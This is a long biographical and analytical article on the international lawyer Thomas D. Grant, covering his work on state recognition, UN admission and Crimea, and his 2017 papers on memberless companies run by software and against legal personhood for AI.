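# Thomas D. Grant: an international lawyer's career and his writings on artificial intelligence

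## Legal training, Cambridge posts and work on states and international organizations, 1991 to 2015

Thomas D. Grant is an American international lawyer at the University of Cambridge, where he is a Senior Research Fellow of Wolfson College and a Fellow of the Lauterpacht Centre for International Law. He became known for his books on the recognition of states, admission to the United Nations and Russia's seizure of Crimea. From 2016 to 2019 he also held a research fellowship at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies artificial intelligence (AI), and began to write about how the law should deal with software that acts on its own.

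Grant's earlier work bears on his writing about AI because lawyers who write about AI often discuss whether a legal system might treat an AI system as a person, with its own rights and duties. He had spent two decades studying states and international organizations, which are abstract entities that can own property, sign treaties and go to court. In 2017 he and two co-authors cited international organizations as a warning about what could go wrong if lawmakers gave machines the same legal status.

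### Career to 2015

Grant took a first degree in European history at Harvard in 1991 and a law degree at Yale in 1994. He then spent a year as a law clerk, assisting a judge on the federal appeals court for the First Circuit. In 1995 he went to Cambridge on a US government Fulbright scholarship to begin a doctorate in international law, which he received in 2000. According to his George Mason University profile, *Thomas Dale Grant*, he studied there under Christopher Greenwood and James Crawford. Both later became judges of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court that hears disputes between states. Crawford had written *The Creation of States in International Law* (1979), which any newcomer to the subject had to take into account.

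Grant spent 1999–2000 at the Max Planck Institute for international law in Heidelberg and the next two years as a junior research fellow of St Anne's College, Oxford. His fellowships at Wolfson and the Lauterpacht Centre began in 2002, according to *Thomas D Grant*, an author page on the bookseller LoveReading's site. He later spent periods of leave in Heidelberg again, at the United States Institute of Peace in Washington and, in 2013–14, at the Hoover Institution at Stanford.

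He practised law throughout. His curriculum vitae on the University of Cambridge website lists him as principal associate to Crawford from 2002 to 2013, working on advocacy and advice in international law. In 2009 he assisted the United Kingdom's counsel when the ICJ considered whether Kosovo's declaration of independence from Serbia had broken international law. The Court concluded in 2010 that it had not. From 2011 he was counsel for Thailand in *Cambodia v. Thailand*, a dispute at the same court over the meaning of its 1962 judgment awarding the border temple of Preah Vihear to Cambodia. From 2013 to 2016 he acted for Viet Nam in *Philippines v. China*, the arbitration over China's claims in the South China Sea. Viet Nam was not a party to the case, but it had its own claims in the same waters and attended as an observer state.

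In *Aggression against Ukraine*, Grant (2015) described his previous fourteen years as a mix of advocacy, largely in cases between states, and research and teaching, mostly as a generalist. In two 2017 judgments, the UK Supreme Court cited his commentary on state immunity, the rule that shields one state from the courts of another.

### Legal persons and the recognition of states

A legal person is any entity that has rights and duties under a legal system, whether a human being, a company or a state. The status of being a legal person is called legal personhood, or, more often among international lawyers, "legal personality". Legal persons need not all have the same rights and duties; a company, for example, can own land and sue its debtors but cannot marry or vote.

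An international organization is a body that states set up, usually by treaty, with a legal existence separate from theirs. After assassins killed the United Nations mediator in Jerusalem in 1948, the General Assembly asked the ICJ whether the UN itself, as distinct from the mediator's country, could claim compensation from the state responsible. The Court held in 1949 that it could. It found that the UN was an international person, though not a state, and that its rights and duties depended on the purposes for which its founders had created it.

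An international organization has a founding treaty that lawyers can read, but states in general have no such document and no registry for new ones. Existing states instead use recognition, the act by which they accept that an entity is a state or that a body is its government. International lawyers have long disagreed about its legal effect. On the declaratory view, an entity becomes a state as soon as it meets certain criteria, and recognition only acknowledges the fact. On the constitutive view, recognition makes the entity a state, so one that nobody recognizes is not a state, even if it appears to function as one.

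Both views are hard to apply to real cases. If recognition creates states, an entity that half the world recognizes both is and is not a state, and an unrecognized regime could argue that international law does not bind it. If the facts alone make a state, someone still has to judge them, and governments have not done so consistently. Rhodesia after 1965 had a population, a territory and a white-minority government in firm control, but no other state recognized it. Somalia had no effective government for most of the 1990s but kept its seat at the UN.

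Lawyers usually cite the criteria for statehood in the Montevideo Convention, which American states signed in 1933. It requires a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. In 1929, arbitrators in a case against Poland had applied a looser test. They held that a state's territory needed only "sufficient consistency", even if its boundaries were unsettled, as long as the state actually exercised independent public authority there. Lawyers still quote both formulas, but neither has settled the debate. *The Making of States* (Cambridge University Press, 2024) describes the law of state creation as "notoriously contentious and complex".

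Grant addressed the problem twice in 1999. His article "Defining Statehood: The Montevideo Convention and Its Discontents", in the *Columbia Journal of Transnational Law*, examined the convention's list of criteria and the dissatisfaction with it. The list was older than the treaty. The jurist Georg Jellinek had defined the state by its territory, people and public power in a treatise of 1900, and *To Be or Not to Be*, a later article on state creation, cites Jellinek and Grant together. One of the four Montevideo criteria, a capacity for foreign relations, looks more like a result of statehood than a test for it. The criteria also don't exclude an entity that a foreign army has just carved out of a neighbouring state, the situation Grant would write about fifteen years later.

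His book *The Recognition of States*, from the same year, covers the declaratory and constitutive theories at length and then turns to how governments actually decide. A reviewer in the *American Journal of International Law* wrote in 2001 that the theoretical half "follows well-worked furrows" and that the half on practice was far more valuable. In that second half, Grant reconstructs how the European Union decided whether and when to recognize the republics that emerged from Yugoslavia. The reviewer was persuaded by his conclusion that an expectation was emerging, at least in Europe, that states would handle recognition collectively.

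The Yugoslav episode gives reasons both to hold this view and to doubt it, because European governments agreed on a collective procedure with published criteria and then overrode it when it suited them. In December 1991 the member states of the European Community adopted common guidelines for recognizing new states. Candidates had to meet conditions such as accepting existing frontiers and guaranteeing minority rights, and a commission of constitutional judges under Robert Badinter would advise on each application. The commission found that Macedonia qualified and that Croatia did not yet fully qualify. The Community recognized Croatia within days but made Macedonia wait because Greece objected to its name.

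Later practice has given Grant's thesis less support. When Kosovo declared independence in 2008, the European Union's members agreed only that each would decide for itself, and five of them still withhold recognition. Grant was describing a real development, in the decade when a unified European foreign policy looked most likely, but it did not become a rule.

### Admission to the United Nations

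Each government still decides alone whether to recognize a state, but UN membership is the nearest thing to a collective verdict on statehood. Article 4 of the UN Charter opens membership to "peace-loving states" that accept the Charter's obligations and, in the organization's judgment, are able and willing to carry them out. The General Assembly decides, but only on a recommendation from the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

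According to Imseis's *On membership of the United Nations and the State of Palestine* (2021), the UN admitted nine of 31 applicants between 1945 and 1955, because each side in the Cold War blocked applicants friendly to the other. In 1948 the General Assembly asked the ICJ whether a member could lawfully make its vote depend on conditions that Article 4 does not contain. A majority of the judges held that it could not, because the article's five conditions were exhaustive (the applicant must be a state, be peace-loving, accept the obligations, be able to carry them out and be willing to do so). A government could consider political factors only if they related, in good faith, to one of these conditions. In particular, it could not block one applicant until another was admitted.

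The deadlock ended in 1955, when East and West dropped their objections to each other's candidates and the UN admitted sixteen states together. This was more or less the method that the judges had ruled out.

Grant made this turn the centre of *Admission to the United Nations* (2009), which Imseis calls the leading study of Article 4. He argues that admission went from selective to nearly automatic without any change to the text. After the package deal of 1955, he writes, the substantive criteria "came scarcely to be implemented at all", and by the time of the book there was a presumption that any state that applied would be admitted. Grant treats statehood as the one criterion that still mattered after the others, such as being peace-loving, had fallen into disuse. His hard cases are therefore those where statehood itself was in dispute: the divided Germany and Korea, Taiwan, and Kosovo.

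Grant devotes part of a chapter to the legal problem this raises. A formal amendment of the Charter needs ratification by two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, and no amendment was ratified in 1955. Either the members were interpreting Article 4 when they stopped applying most of it, or they amended it by conduct. The first explanation requires a very broad meaning of "interpret", and the second implies that the members of an organization can change its founding treaty by ignoring parts of it for long enough.

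Grant opens the book with what he calls the constitutive function of admission, returning to the 1999 debate in a more practical form. Recognition by one government does little to settle whether an entity is a state, but admission makes further argument on the question mostly pointless. It also gives the entity a vote in the General Assembly and access to the ICJ. A presumption then protects the membership from later doubts, so a state does not lose its seat when its government collapses.

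Jan Klabbers, a specialist in the law of international organizations, reviewed the book in the *International Organizations Law Review* in 2010 and called it "a well-nigh brilliant study" of a phenomenon that scholars had neglected. The quotation comes from an extract on Grant's own university page, which is unlikely to include any reservations Klabbers had.

Palestine's application for UN membership, made in September 2011, is the best test of the thesis since publication. A committee of the Security Council could not agree to recommend admission, chiefly, on Imseis's account, because the United States maintained that Palestine was not a state. The General Assembly made Palestine a non-member observer state in 2012, which let it join treaties, and 139 UN members had recognized it by 2021. Imseis uses Grant's findings to argue that if the UN has read Article 4 so permissively for everybody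 else, its strict reading for Palestine was an exception produced by American pressure.

The case can also be used against the thesis. Imseis counts 87 successful applications since 1963, all but five of them without objection. That count leaves out applicants that a permanent member kept out and those that never applied because they knew one would, so it does not show that admission is nearly automatic. Grant established that the criteria for admission lost their force, but permanent members can still veto applicants, and for the few entities whose statehood a great power disputes, the decision is as political as it was in 1950.

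### Stable borders and the annexation of Crimea

Grant began *Aggression against Ukraine* in March 2014, the month Russia annexed Crimea, and finished it the following February. He argues in the book that the stability of borders is the "foundational value" of international law. The George Mason University profile uses the stronger phrase "chief principle".

Grant's argument starts from the fact that power is territorial. Police forces, armies, tax offices and regulators all work within a territory, and even the largest multinational company has few options if the local police close its offices. The law therefore divides responsibility by territory too. Grant remarks that nobody asks the government of Cambodia to answer for what the police do in Caracas. This division works only if states agree on their borders. After 1945 they very largely did, and they gave up using force to change them.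 The laws of trade, investment and human rights developed on the basis of that settlement. Grant complains that lawyers in those fields have come to think the system sustains itself and have forgotten that it depends on the settlement.

The causal step in Grant's argument is the most open to challenge. He says it is no coincidence that settled borders and modern international law arrived together. But nuclear deterrence and American predominance arrived at the same time, and either might explain both the settled borders and the growth of legal institutions. This objection doesn't affect a weaker version of his claim, that much of international law would be hard to operate without settled borders, whatever produced them.

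Grant derives a special rule about breaches of the foundational value. Ordinarily, when state A wrongs state B, A owes B reparation and third states are not involved. When A takes B's territory by force, every other state also has a duty not to recognize the change. This duty greatly qualifies the usual view that governments may grant or withhold recognition as they please. Crimea showed why it is needed. Russia recognized Crimea as an independent state on 17 March 2014 and signed a treaty with it on its accession to Russia the next day. Recognition served to create a party that could sign the treaty. If recognition could make a territory a state and governments were entirely free to grant it, it is hard to see what would have been wrong with that.

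The political scientist Tyushka (2017), in a review essay also titled *Aggression Against Ukraine*, lists eight other Russian justifications that Grant examines and rejects. They include the agreements that allowed Russia's Black Sea Fleet to use Crimean ports, danger to Russians abroad, an invitation from Ukraine, and the Crimeans' right of self-determination. Grant takes most seriously a different kind of argument, that NATO's intervention in Kosovo in 1999 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003 had already destroyed the rules. He replies that a precedent has to be comparable. The intervention in Kosovo came after a humanitarian calamity and was followed by eight years of international administration and negotiation, and no intervening state annexed the territory. The invaders of Iraq replaced its government but left its borders unchanged. Grant adds that even a grave breach of the law does not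 abolish it.

The distinction is sound for territory, but it does little to answer people who objected to the Iraq war for reasons other than borders. Grant had worked on the Kosovo dispute before he assisted British counsel at the ICJ, having advised a group called the Free Kosovar Society in 2005–06.

His claim that Crimea was almost without parallel needs qualification. In the preface he calls Iraq's annexation of Kuwait in 1990 the only episode quite like it. He made the same comparison in *Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine* (2015), an article for general readers, where he also cited Russia's 2008 war in Georgia. He excludes Argentina's attempt to take the Falklands, Indonesia's attempt to take East Timor and India's takeover of Goa because the targets were colonial territories, not parts of an existing state. That explanation does not cover the Golan Heights, which Israel captured from Syria,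 a UN member, in 1967 and brought under its own law in 1981. The Security Council declared the 1981 step null and void, but Israel still holds the territory.

Tyushka admired the book and recommended it to Ukrainian officials preparing cases for international courts. He mostly criticizes omissions, such as the role of the international observers at the Crimean referendum. His deeper criticism is that Grant's answer to annexation is narrowly legal, because the only duty Grant derives is a duty not to recognize it, with sanctions as a natural companion to that duty. The book contains little about how Ukraine might get its territory back. Grant did warn in 2015 that further annexations were possible, and in September 2022 Russia claimed four more Ukrainian regions. Most states refused to recognize those claims as well, which has denied Russia valid title but has not removed its troops.

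Grant had meant to spend the year at Stanford on a long study of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor between the world wars. The study was about communities and groups that sought a hearing at the League although they were not states, or although governments disagreed about whether they were. In *International Responsibility and the Admission of States to the United Nations* (2009), he had also asked whether admitting a new state can breach an obligation, and whether those who made the decision might then owe reparation. Throughout this work, he examined who decides that an entity counts in law, and what follows from the decision for the entity and for those who admit it.

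## Entry into AI law: how a company could house software, 2016 to 2017

At the Leverhulme Centre, where he stayed until August 2019, Grant led a research exercise on AI and autonomous weapons, according to *Dr Thomas Grant*, a profile by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. In 2017 he also taught AI and international law as a visiting professor at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland. He returned to the Leverhulme Centre in 2022–23 to supervise students on its master's course in AI ethics.

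Grant seems to have published nothing on weapons while he held the post, though he may have dealt with the subject in seminars or private advice. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists two AI papers under his name, both from 2017, and neither is about weapons. One argues against making AI a legal person. The other, which began to circulate in October 2016, explains how existing company law might give software most of the benefits of legal personhood.

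*Company Law and Autonomous Systems* examines how the law of four countries could provide legal "housing" for an autonomous system, meaning software or another programmed arrangement that acts without continuing human direction. The paper followed a workshop in Munich that the University of St. Gallen paid for. Its six authors are Shawn Bayern of Florida State University, Thomas Burri and Daniel Häusermann of St. Gallen, Florian Möslein of Marburg, and Grant and Richard Williams of Cambridge. They state that they contributed equally, so Grant's share is uncertain. Bayern developed the American theory, and the German, Swiss and British sections match the specialisms of Möslein, Häusermann and Williams. Burri and Grant, the two international lawyers, most likely wrote the later discussion of constitutional rights, public policy and companies that operate across borders.

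### Bayern's theory and the memberless company

American states allow businesses to form as limited liability companies (LLCs). An LLC's owners, called members, are not personally liable for its debts, and they can arrange its affairs almost however they like in a contract called the operating agreement. In articles of 2014 and 2015, Bayern had pointed out that this contract can refer to things outside itself. It could require the company to buy heating oil whenever a thermometer reading falls below a certain point, or to do whatever a particular program outputs. Bayern calls this the "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle". The company has legal rights, and the agreement turns the program's outputs into the company's decisions, although the program itself gains no rights.

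Philosophers and lawyers had argued for decades about what a machine would have to be like to deserve legal personhood. Bayern's route avoids the question because company law does not require the program to be intelligent.

The paper's main example is an online storage service. Customers pay the program, perhaps in cryptocurrency, and the program uses the money to rent space from suppliers such as Amazon or Oracle and returns files on request. A founder who wanted the service to run without an owner would take five steps:

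1. The founder sets up an LLC and files the paperwork with the state, as its only member.
2. The founder and the LLC enter into an operating agreement.
3. The agreement provides that the LLC will act as the storage program determines, within any limits the founder cares to add.
4. The founder transfers to the LLC whatever equipment the program runs on.
5. The founder withdraws.

The result is a company with no members. If the scheme works, the LLC still exists in law, owns the equipment and the money, and is a party to every storage contract. A customer whose files are lost can sue it. A defendant that does not respond to a lawsuit loses by default, so Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, suggested that the founder could put a lawyer on retainer before leaving.

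The last step is the contentious one. State laws usually dissolve an LLC that stays without members for too long. The uniform act on which many states base their statutes allows 90 days to find a new member, and New York allows 180. But New York's statute also permits any "other period as is provided for in the operating agreement", and Bayern reads the uniform act the same way. On that reading, a founder could write a period of a thousand years into the agreement.

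### Obstacles in Germany, Switzerland and Britain

A German limited liability company (a GmbH) must have at least one member when it is formed, but it can lose its last member later, for instance if the sole owner dies and leaves the shares to the company itself. German lawyers have argued since 1915 about what happens then. A few think the company can continue indefinitely. The prevailing opinion is that it can exist only for a transitional period before dissolution, chiefly on the ground that a company without members has nobody to make decisions.

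Bayern and colleagues reply that this reason loses much of its force once a program can make the decisions. It is the paper's most original argument, since it gives a practical point to a puzzle that had interested almost nobody but professors. It does not get the founder all the way, however, because German law also requires a GmbH's directors to be human. (The authors also state that the sole member must be a human being. That is a mistake, as German corporations routinely own subsidiaries of this type.)

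A Swiss foundation looks more promising, because it never has members. It is a fund dedicated to a purpose, and the purpose can be eccentric. The storage service would probably qualify, since it benefits its users, but a program that ran only for its own sake might not, because it would have no beneficiary. The foundation also needs a board of human trustees, normally at least three, and a public authority supervises it permanently. Trustees who let the program decide could be liable for its decisions as if they had made them.

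British companies need at least one human director, but a limited liability partnership (LLP) needs none, and its two required members can be companies. These members could agree to adopt the program's acts as the partnership's and then not interfere with the program. A bolder option is for both to withdraw at the same moment. A member who lets an LLP run for more than six months with fewer than two members becomes personally liable, but here no member would remain. The authors doubt that such a partnership would last, because a creditor could ask a court to wind it up, and the registrar might eventually strike it off since nobody could sign its accounts. They conclude that a British founder would do better to keep two members.

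None of these forms is as flexible as the American LLC, but an American LLC can do business abroad. The paper leaves open whether Germany, for example, would have to accept an LLC with no members. Grant had spent years on the equivalent problem for states, where one government must decide how to treat an entity that others have accepted.

### What worried the authors

The authors take "no specific normative position" on whether such companies are desirable, and Burri's *How to Bestow Legal Personality on Your Artificial Intelligence*, a summary from November 2016, repeats the disclaimer. The disclaimer is a little hard to reconcile with the word "blueprint" in the paper's subtitle, or with the effort the authors put into answering the German objection. Still, this paper doesn't contradict the one Grant wrote with Joanna Bryson and Mihailis Diamantis, because a lawyer can show that a loophole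 exists and also think that legislators shouldn't open a wider one.

The paper's second half is mostly about what could go wrong. Companies have some constitutional rights, which in the United States include spending money to influence elections. A court might grant a memberless company the same rights because it is a legal person like any other, or refuse them all on the theory that a company has rights only because people act through it. The paper also describes a middle course, in which the company could defend its property but not claim free speech to influence voters. It does not choose between the three.

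They are also uneasy about the trick the scheme depends on. The rules for companies that have lost their members exist so that heirs can take over and creditors can be paid. A founder who uses them to keep a company going for ever turns an emergency measure into a permanent arrangement. They mention *Jarndyce v. Jarndyce*, the endless inheritance case in Dickens's *Bleak House*. That case stopped when legal fees had used up the estate, but a storage service that covered its own costs would not have even that limit.

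Once the founder has withdrawn, there may be nobody with the power to amend the operating agreement, even if its terms turn out badly. Organizations that run on blockchains (shared ledgers that many computers maintain) had already faced this problem when instructions built into their code proved unwise. A memberless company that needed to adapt would presumably hire a programmer, who might then be the only person with real influence over it, despite never having been appointed to run it. Company law imposes duties on directors but few or none on programmers.

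Of the worries Grant and his co-authors raised, the one that has held up best is that managers may come to rely on a useful program until their approval is a formality. This could happen even where the law keeps humans in charge, with no memberless company involved. The co-authors also expected AI to remain "specific and sectorial" for the foreseeable future, and that forecast has failed. By 2026 an AI agent called Luna, which had no legal status of its own, was choosing the stock, setting the prices and hiring the staff at a San Francisco shop, in an experiment that Quinn (2026) describes in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*.

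### Two kinds of critic

Matthew Scherer thought the scheme would fail in court. As Bayern summarizes it, Scherer's argument in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) relied on how the statutes define an LLC. New York's statute defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", so a company with no members is no longer an LLC. The uniform act assumes that either members or managers will run the company. His broader argument was that a company with no humans in it is so far from anything legislators intended that judges would treat the result as absurd.

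Bayern answers the textual points well. New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and the same statute provides for periods in which an LLC has no members. Virginia lets people create an LLC before it has any members and sets no default deadline for replacing the last member who leaves. Even a dissolved company continues to exist while it winds up its affairs, which can take years, and it can still sue during that time.

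Bayern is less convincing on what the legislators intended. A law that gives a company 180 days to find a new member is weak evidence that the company may operate without one permanently. The Virginia rule exists for "shelf" companies, which lawyers prepare in advance and keep until a client wants one, and Bayern concedes that these differ from a business run by software. A judge who considered the laws' purpose could accept most of his reading of the text and still reject his conclusion.

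If a memberless company is not possible, Bayern argues, the founder could use other arrangements. Two LLCs could each become the sole member of the other before the founder withdraws from both. Or an LLC could have 1,000 scattered members and a rule that 990 of them must agree to any change, with 20 paid in advance to vote no. Scherer appears to accept that such arrangements could work in practice. Only one state would have to allow them, because American courts decide a company's internal affairs under the law of the state where it was formed.

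Bayern also doubts that a judge would face the question in the abstract. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out and sue. It is unclear what wrong they have suffered, or who should get the house if they win.

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, reacted in the opposite way from Scherer. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepted that Bayern was right about the law and found this alarming. LoPucki argued that companies without human controllers would do best in crime, because they are hard to catch and impossible to punish. A legal identity would let software trade and build up wealth while hiding what it is. Governments could do little about it, because American states compete for the fees that companies pay, many states don't know who controls the companies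 they register, and a company that dislikes one state's rules can move to another.

LoPucki also claims that algorithms can lawfully have sole control of most types of company in most countries. This is hard to reconcile with the requirements for human directors and trustees that Grant and his co-authors found in Germany, Switzerland and Britain. The disagreement may be over what control means, since a director who approves whatever a program proposes satisfies the law without controlling the company.

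In *Autonomous Organizations* (2021), Bayern argued that such entities are less frightening than they sound and could be useful, according to a summary by the American Law Institute. He had given part of the reason in his 2019 essay, which argued that a state can still regulate, sue or dissolve a memberless company, and should respond to the harm a company does rather than to its lack of members. But this assumes that the state can find the company and tell what it is. Bayern points out that operating agreements are private and that a founder could name a false member. He takes this to show that a ban would be futile, but it is also much of what LoPucki feared. Secret ownership protects human criminals too, so the most useful response is probably to make companies disclose who controls them, whatever one thinks about AI.

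### The scheme by late 2026

Nobody seems to have tested the full scheme. By late 2026, no court ruling on it was known, and no founder had publicly announced a company that had completed all five steps. The lack of known examples proves little because operating agreements are private. In August 2026, The Innovation Attorney, a lawyer's newsletter, still treated whether AI may run a company as a question no court had decided.

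Vermont lets an LLC provide for its governance "in whole or in part, through blockchain technology", and Reyes (2021), in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, identifies several states that have changed their laws to accommodate businesses run entirely by code. These laws support Bayern's idea that a company can adopt a program's decisions, but they don't settle whether it can lose all its members. Idaho and Utah, by contrast, have passed laws against legal personhood for AI, which *Legal Personhood of Potential People* discusses. A supporter of Bayern could argue that these bans don't affect his scheme, because the legal person in it is the company.

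The closest thing to an official trial is a plan in Delaware, where more than two thirds of the Fortune 500 companies are registered. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, describe an "artificial intelligence company" that an AI agent would run. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay heads Norm Ai, which sells AI compliance software and helped design the plan.

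Under the draft bill, the company could own property, make contracts and go to court, but it would have one human or corporate member, who must keep it adequately funded. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* (2026) adds that each company would have to keep a log of its actions and tell the people it deals with that it is a test entity. The scheme would run for 30 months and exclude banking. Delaware would accept the first half of Bayern's theory, that software can make a company's decisions, but would not let the last member leave.

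Creditors would still not normally be able to reach the member's own money, except in cases such as fraud or deliberate lawbreaking. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called this protection too generous, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). On 26 October James Comer, who chairs the Oversight Committee of the US House of Representatives, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan and warned that his inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI schemes. Quinn reported that, as of 19 November, nobody had introduced the draft bill in the state legislature.

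## The 2017 paper with Bryson and Diamantis against legal personhood for AI

A few months after the company-law paper began to circulate, the European Parliament considered a more direct way of giving machines legal rights. On 16 February 2017 it voted by 396 to 123 to ask the European Commission for legislation on robots. One paragraph of the resolution listed options for the Commission to study, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, "in the long run", a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would then have to make good any damage they caused. The resolution was not binding, but it brought an idea from academic journals more attention than it had ever had.

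Grant replied with two co-authors. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist then at the University of Bath, had argued for years that robots should remain tools. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, writes about corporate crime. They took comments from a workshop on AI personhood at Princeton in June 2017 and published "Of, for, and by the people: the legal lacuna of synthetic persons" that September. They use "synthetic person" to mean a purely artificial intelligent entity that the law treats as a legal person. They state in a note that they contributed equally and are listed alphabetically. Bryson wrote on her blog in 2018 that the two lawyers had "way more influence on the paper than I did".

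### The argument

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant start from the premise that legal personhood is a fiction that a legal system grants when it suits the system's purposes. Whether a robot is a legal person therefore doesn't depend on its mind. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, mainly so that nobody could own it. Legislators could do the same for a robot whenever they liked, so the authors ask only whether they should.

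A legal person can also have some rights and duties without having others, as the different rights of children, foreigners and companies show. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant cite the ICJ's opinion, which they date to 1948 instead of 1949, that the United Nations is an international person but not a state. If a parliament declared robots to be persons without saying which rights and duties it meant, the courts would have to guess.

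A legal right or duty may have no practical effect if nobody can enforce it. Ecuador's constitution gives nature a right to respect. Because an ecosystem cannot bring a claim itself, the constitution also gives everyone in Ecuador standing to bring one on nature's behalf. In 2011 private citizens used this standing to win a case against a provincial government whose road works were damaging a watershed. Similarly, for a robot's legal duties to have effect, someone must be able to sue the robot and collect compensation.

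To decide whether robots should be persons, the authors need some account of what law is for. They give legal systems three purposes:

1. to further the material interests of the legal persons they recognize;
2. to enforce moral rights and duties that are weighty enough;
3. to prefer human beings when equally weighty moral rights of a human and another entity conflict.

They admit that the last is "speciesism" but consider it mild, because people who care about an animal or an idol can still ask the law to protect it.

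Bryson, Diamantis and Grant found little moral reason to give AI legal personhood. Philosophers don't agree on what gives an entity moral rights, and the three thought no robot in 2017 had a good claim to them under any plausible test. If later robots might have such a claim, people could decide not to build them. Governments could ban them, as many have banned human cloning, or allow only individual makers to build them on a small scale.

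Among the drawbacks of legal personhood for robots, the authors concentrate on two kinds of abuse. In one, people use robots as liability shields. A business could assign its riskiest work to a robot with its own legal status and refer anyone who got hurt to the robot. Courts sometimes respond to such manoeuvres by veil piercing, which means holding the people who control a legal person liable. Veil piercing is rare and unpredictable, and in 1985 two American scholars, Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, compared it to lightning.

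The paper also gives an older example, from 1926. The Cayuga, a Native American people, had legal personhood in New York but not in international law, so a tribunal hearing Britain's claim on their behalf against the United States dealt with the individual members instead. It could do this because the treaty that set it up required it to apply equity, which allowed it to depart from strict legal form in the interest of fairness. Judges without that power may feel bound to consider only the legal person before them.

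In the other kind of abuse, no human has directed the robot since it was switched on, so there is nobody behind it to find. The law could require its makers to give it money, but once the money was gone, a court would have no other way to hold it accountable, whereas a bankrupt human wrongdoer can still apologize or go to prison.

### The Tin Council, the UN and the Bank for International Settlements

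The main evidence for these fears is the collapse of the International Tin Council, a London-based international organization of more than twenty governments. It tried to keep the price of tin stable by buying the metal when it was cheap and selling when it was expensive. (The paper says the member states wanted to corner the market, which is harsher than the record supports.) In the early 1980s the Council borrowed heavily to hold the price up against a glut. On 24 October 1985 it ran out of money, the price collapsed, and banks and metal brokers were left with claims of about £900 million.

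The creditors sued the member states, several of which were among the richest in the world, and lost in the House of Lords on 26 October 1989. The judges reasoned that a 1972 British order had given the Council "the legal capacities of a body corporate", so the Council itself had made the contracts and it alone owed the debts. No rule of English law made the members liable for them. The creditors could not rely on the treaty between the members, because Parliament had not made it part of English law, and they could not show any rule of international law that helped them. Suing the Council offered little more hope, since it was immune from most lawsuits and had no money.

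Bryson, Diamantis and Grant treat the Tin Council case as a forecast of what would happen to people who dealt with electronic persons. A legislature would create a new kind of legal person without saying who pays if it fails, and judges would then decline to fill the gap. The case is a good example of the liability shield, but not of a robot with nobody behind it, because everyone knew who the Council's members were and that they could pay. The paper mentions a diplomatic settlement only as a theoretical possibility, but in 1990 the governments settled with the creditors for £182.5 million. The creditors recovered a fraction of their money because there were solvent governments to embarrass, and there would be none behind an ownerless robot.

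The difficulty with the UN is the reverse, because it has money that claimants cannot reach. The ICJ ruled that the UN could bring claims half a century before it said, in 1999, that the UN might have to answer for damage it had done. Even then, no court had the power to make it pay. The paper could have cited the cholera that peacekeepers brought to Haiti in 2010. Some 10,000 people died, and in 2016 an American appeals court held that the UN was immune from the victims' lawsuit.

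The third warning is the Bank for International Settlements, which six governments set up by treaty in 1930. It was both a company with shareholders and a person in international law, which was so unusual that its founders added complicated Swiss law provisions in case the idea failed. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant cite it to show how long confusion can last when lawmakers improvise. The litigation ended better than their summary suggests, however. When the bank forced out its private shareholders in 2001, some of them went to a tribunal that the founding governments had provided for, and it ordered the bank to pay them about 50 percent more for their shares. Though the bank was an unusual legal person, it had assets and a designated tribunal, and it could be held to account.

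An international lawyer would know all of these cases, though few writers on robots would have thought of them. They involve questions Grant had studied in his books on states and the UN. The paper's closing pages add another example from international law, the foreign investor who can sue a state under an investment treaty that the state cannot use to sue the investor.

### Critics, and a company with money

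In a Philosophical Disquisitions post, *Should robots be granted the status of legal personhood?* (2017), the legal philosopher John Danaher called the paper the best thing he had read on the subject but made two objections. He thought "fiction" the wrong word, since legal personhood is a social construction like money or marriage, and nobody who talks about money is pretending. That objection changes little in the argument, but his second is more serious. Victims of robots can be left without a remedy whether or not the robots are legal persons, because a company's lawyers can always argue that it could not have foreseen what its machine would do. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant therefore needed to show that personhood would make things worse than existing law does, and Danaher thought they had barely tried. A legislature drafting a statute on electronic persons would at least have to decide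 who pays the victims.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (2020), Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, agrees that states could make AI systems legal persons but thinks the gaps in existing law are "often overstated". A new legal person would take over some of the liability that manufacturers or users bear today, and the victim would lose a better defendant. Chesterman also notes that if a central fund paid the damages, it would really be compulsory insurance, and calling the robot a person would be a formality. He is less comfortable with the preference for humans. He writes that if machines ever became so capable that speciesism was the best reason to deny them rights, the problem might be our status rather than theirs.

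Chesterman's point about insurance also shows the limits of the 2017 argument. The argument is strong when a robot has legal personhood and nothing else, but much weaker when it has assets, insurance and an identifiable owner who must answer for it. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant concede that "very careful planning" might produce ways to hold robots to account. Bryson was blunter in 2018, when she wrote that the point of the article was that there is no way to ensure robots are held to account, because no penalty a court can impose would matter to a machine as prison matters to a human being. But that claim is about punishment, and a victim can be compensated if the machine has money, whether or not a penalty would matter to it.

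Delaware's plan for companies run by AI agents reads almost like a reply to the paper. The draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), requires each company to hold assets worth more than its liabilities plus a minimum sum that the Secretary of State sets, and to keep at least that sum in cash or the equivalent. An agent with a physical office in the state must accept lawsuits on the company's behalf. The bill presumes that the AI intended its actions and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen, so the company could not escape liability by arguing that software has no intentions. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez defend the scheme by arguing that autonomous software will trade anyway, and that a legal identity gives victims "a defined target".

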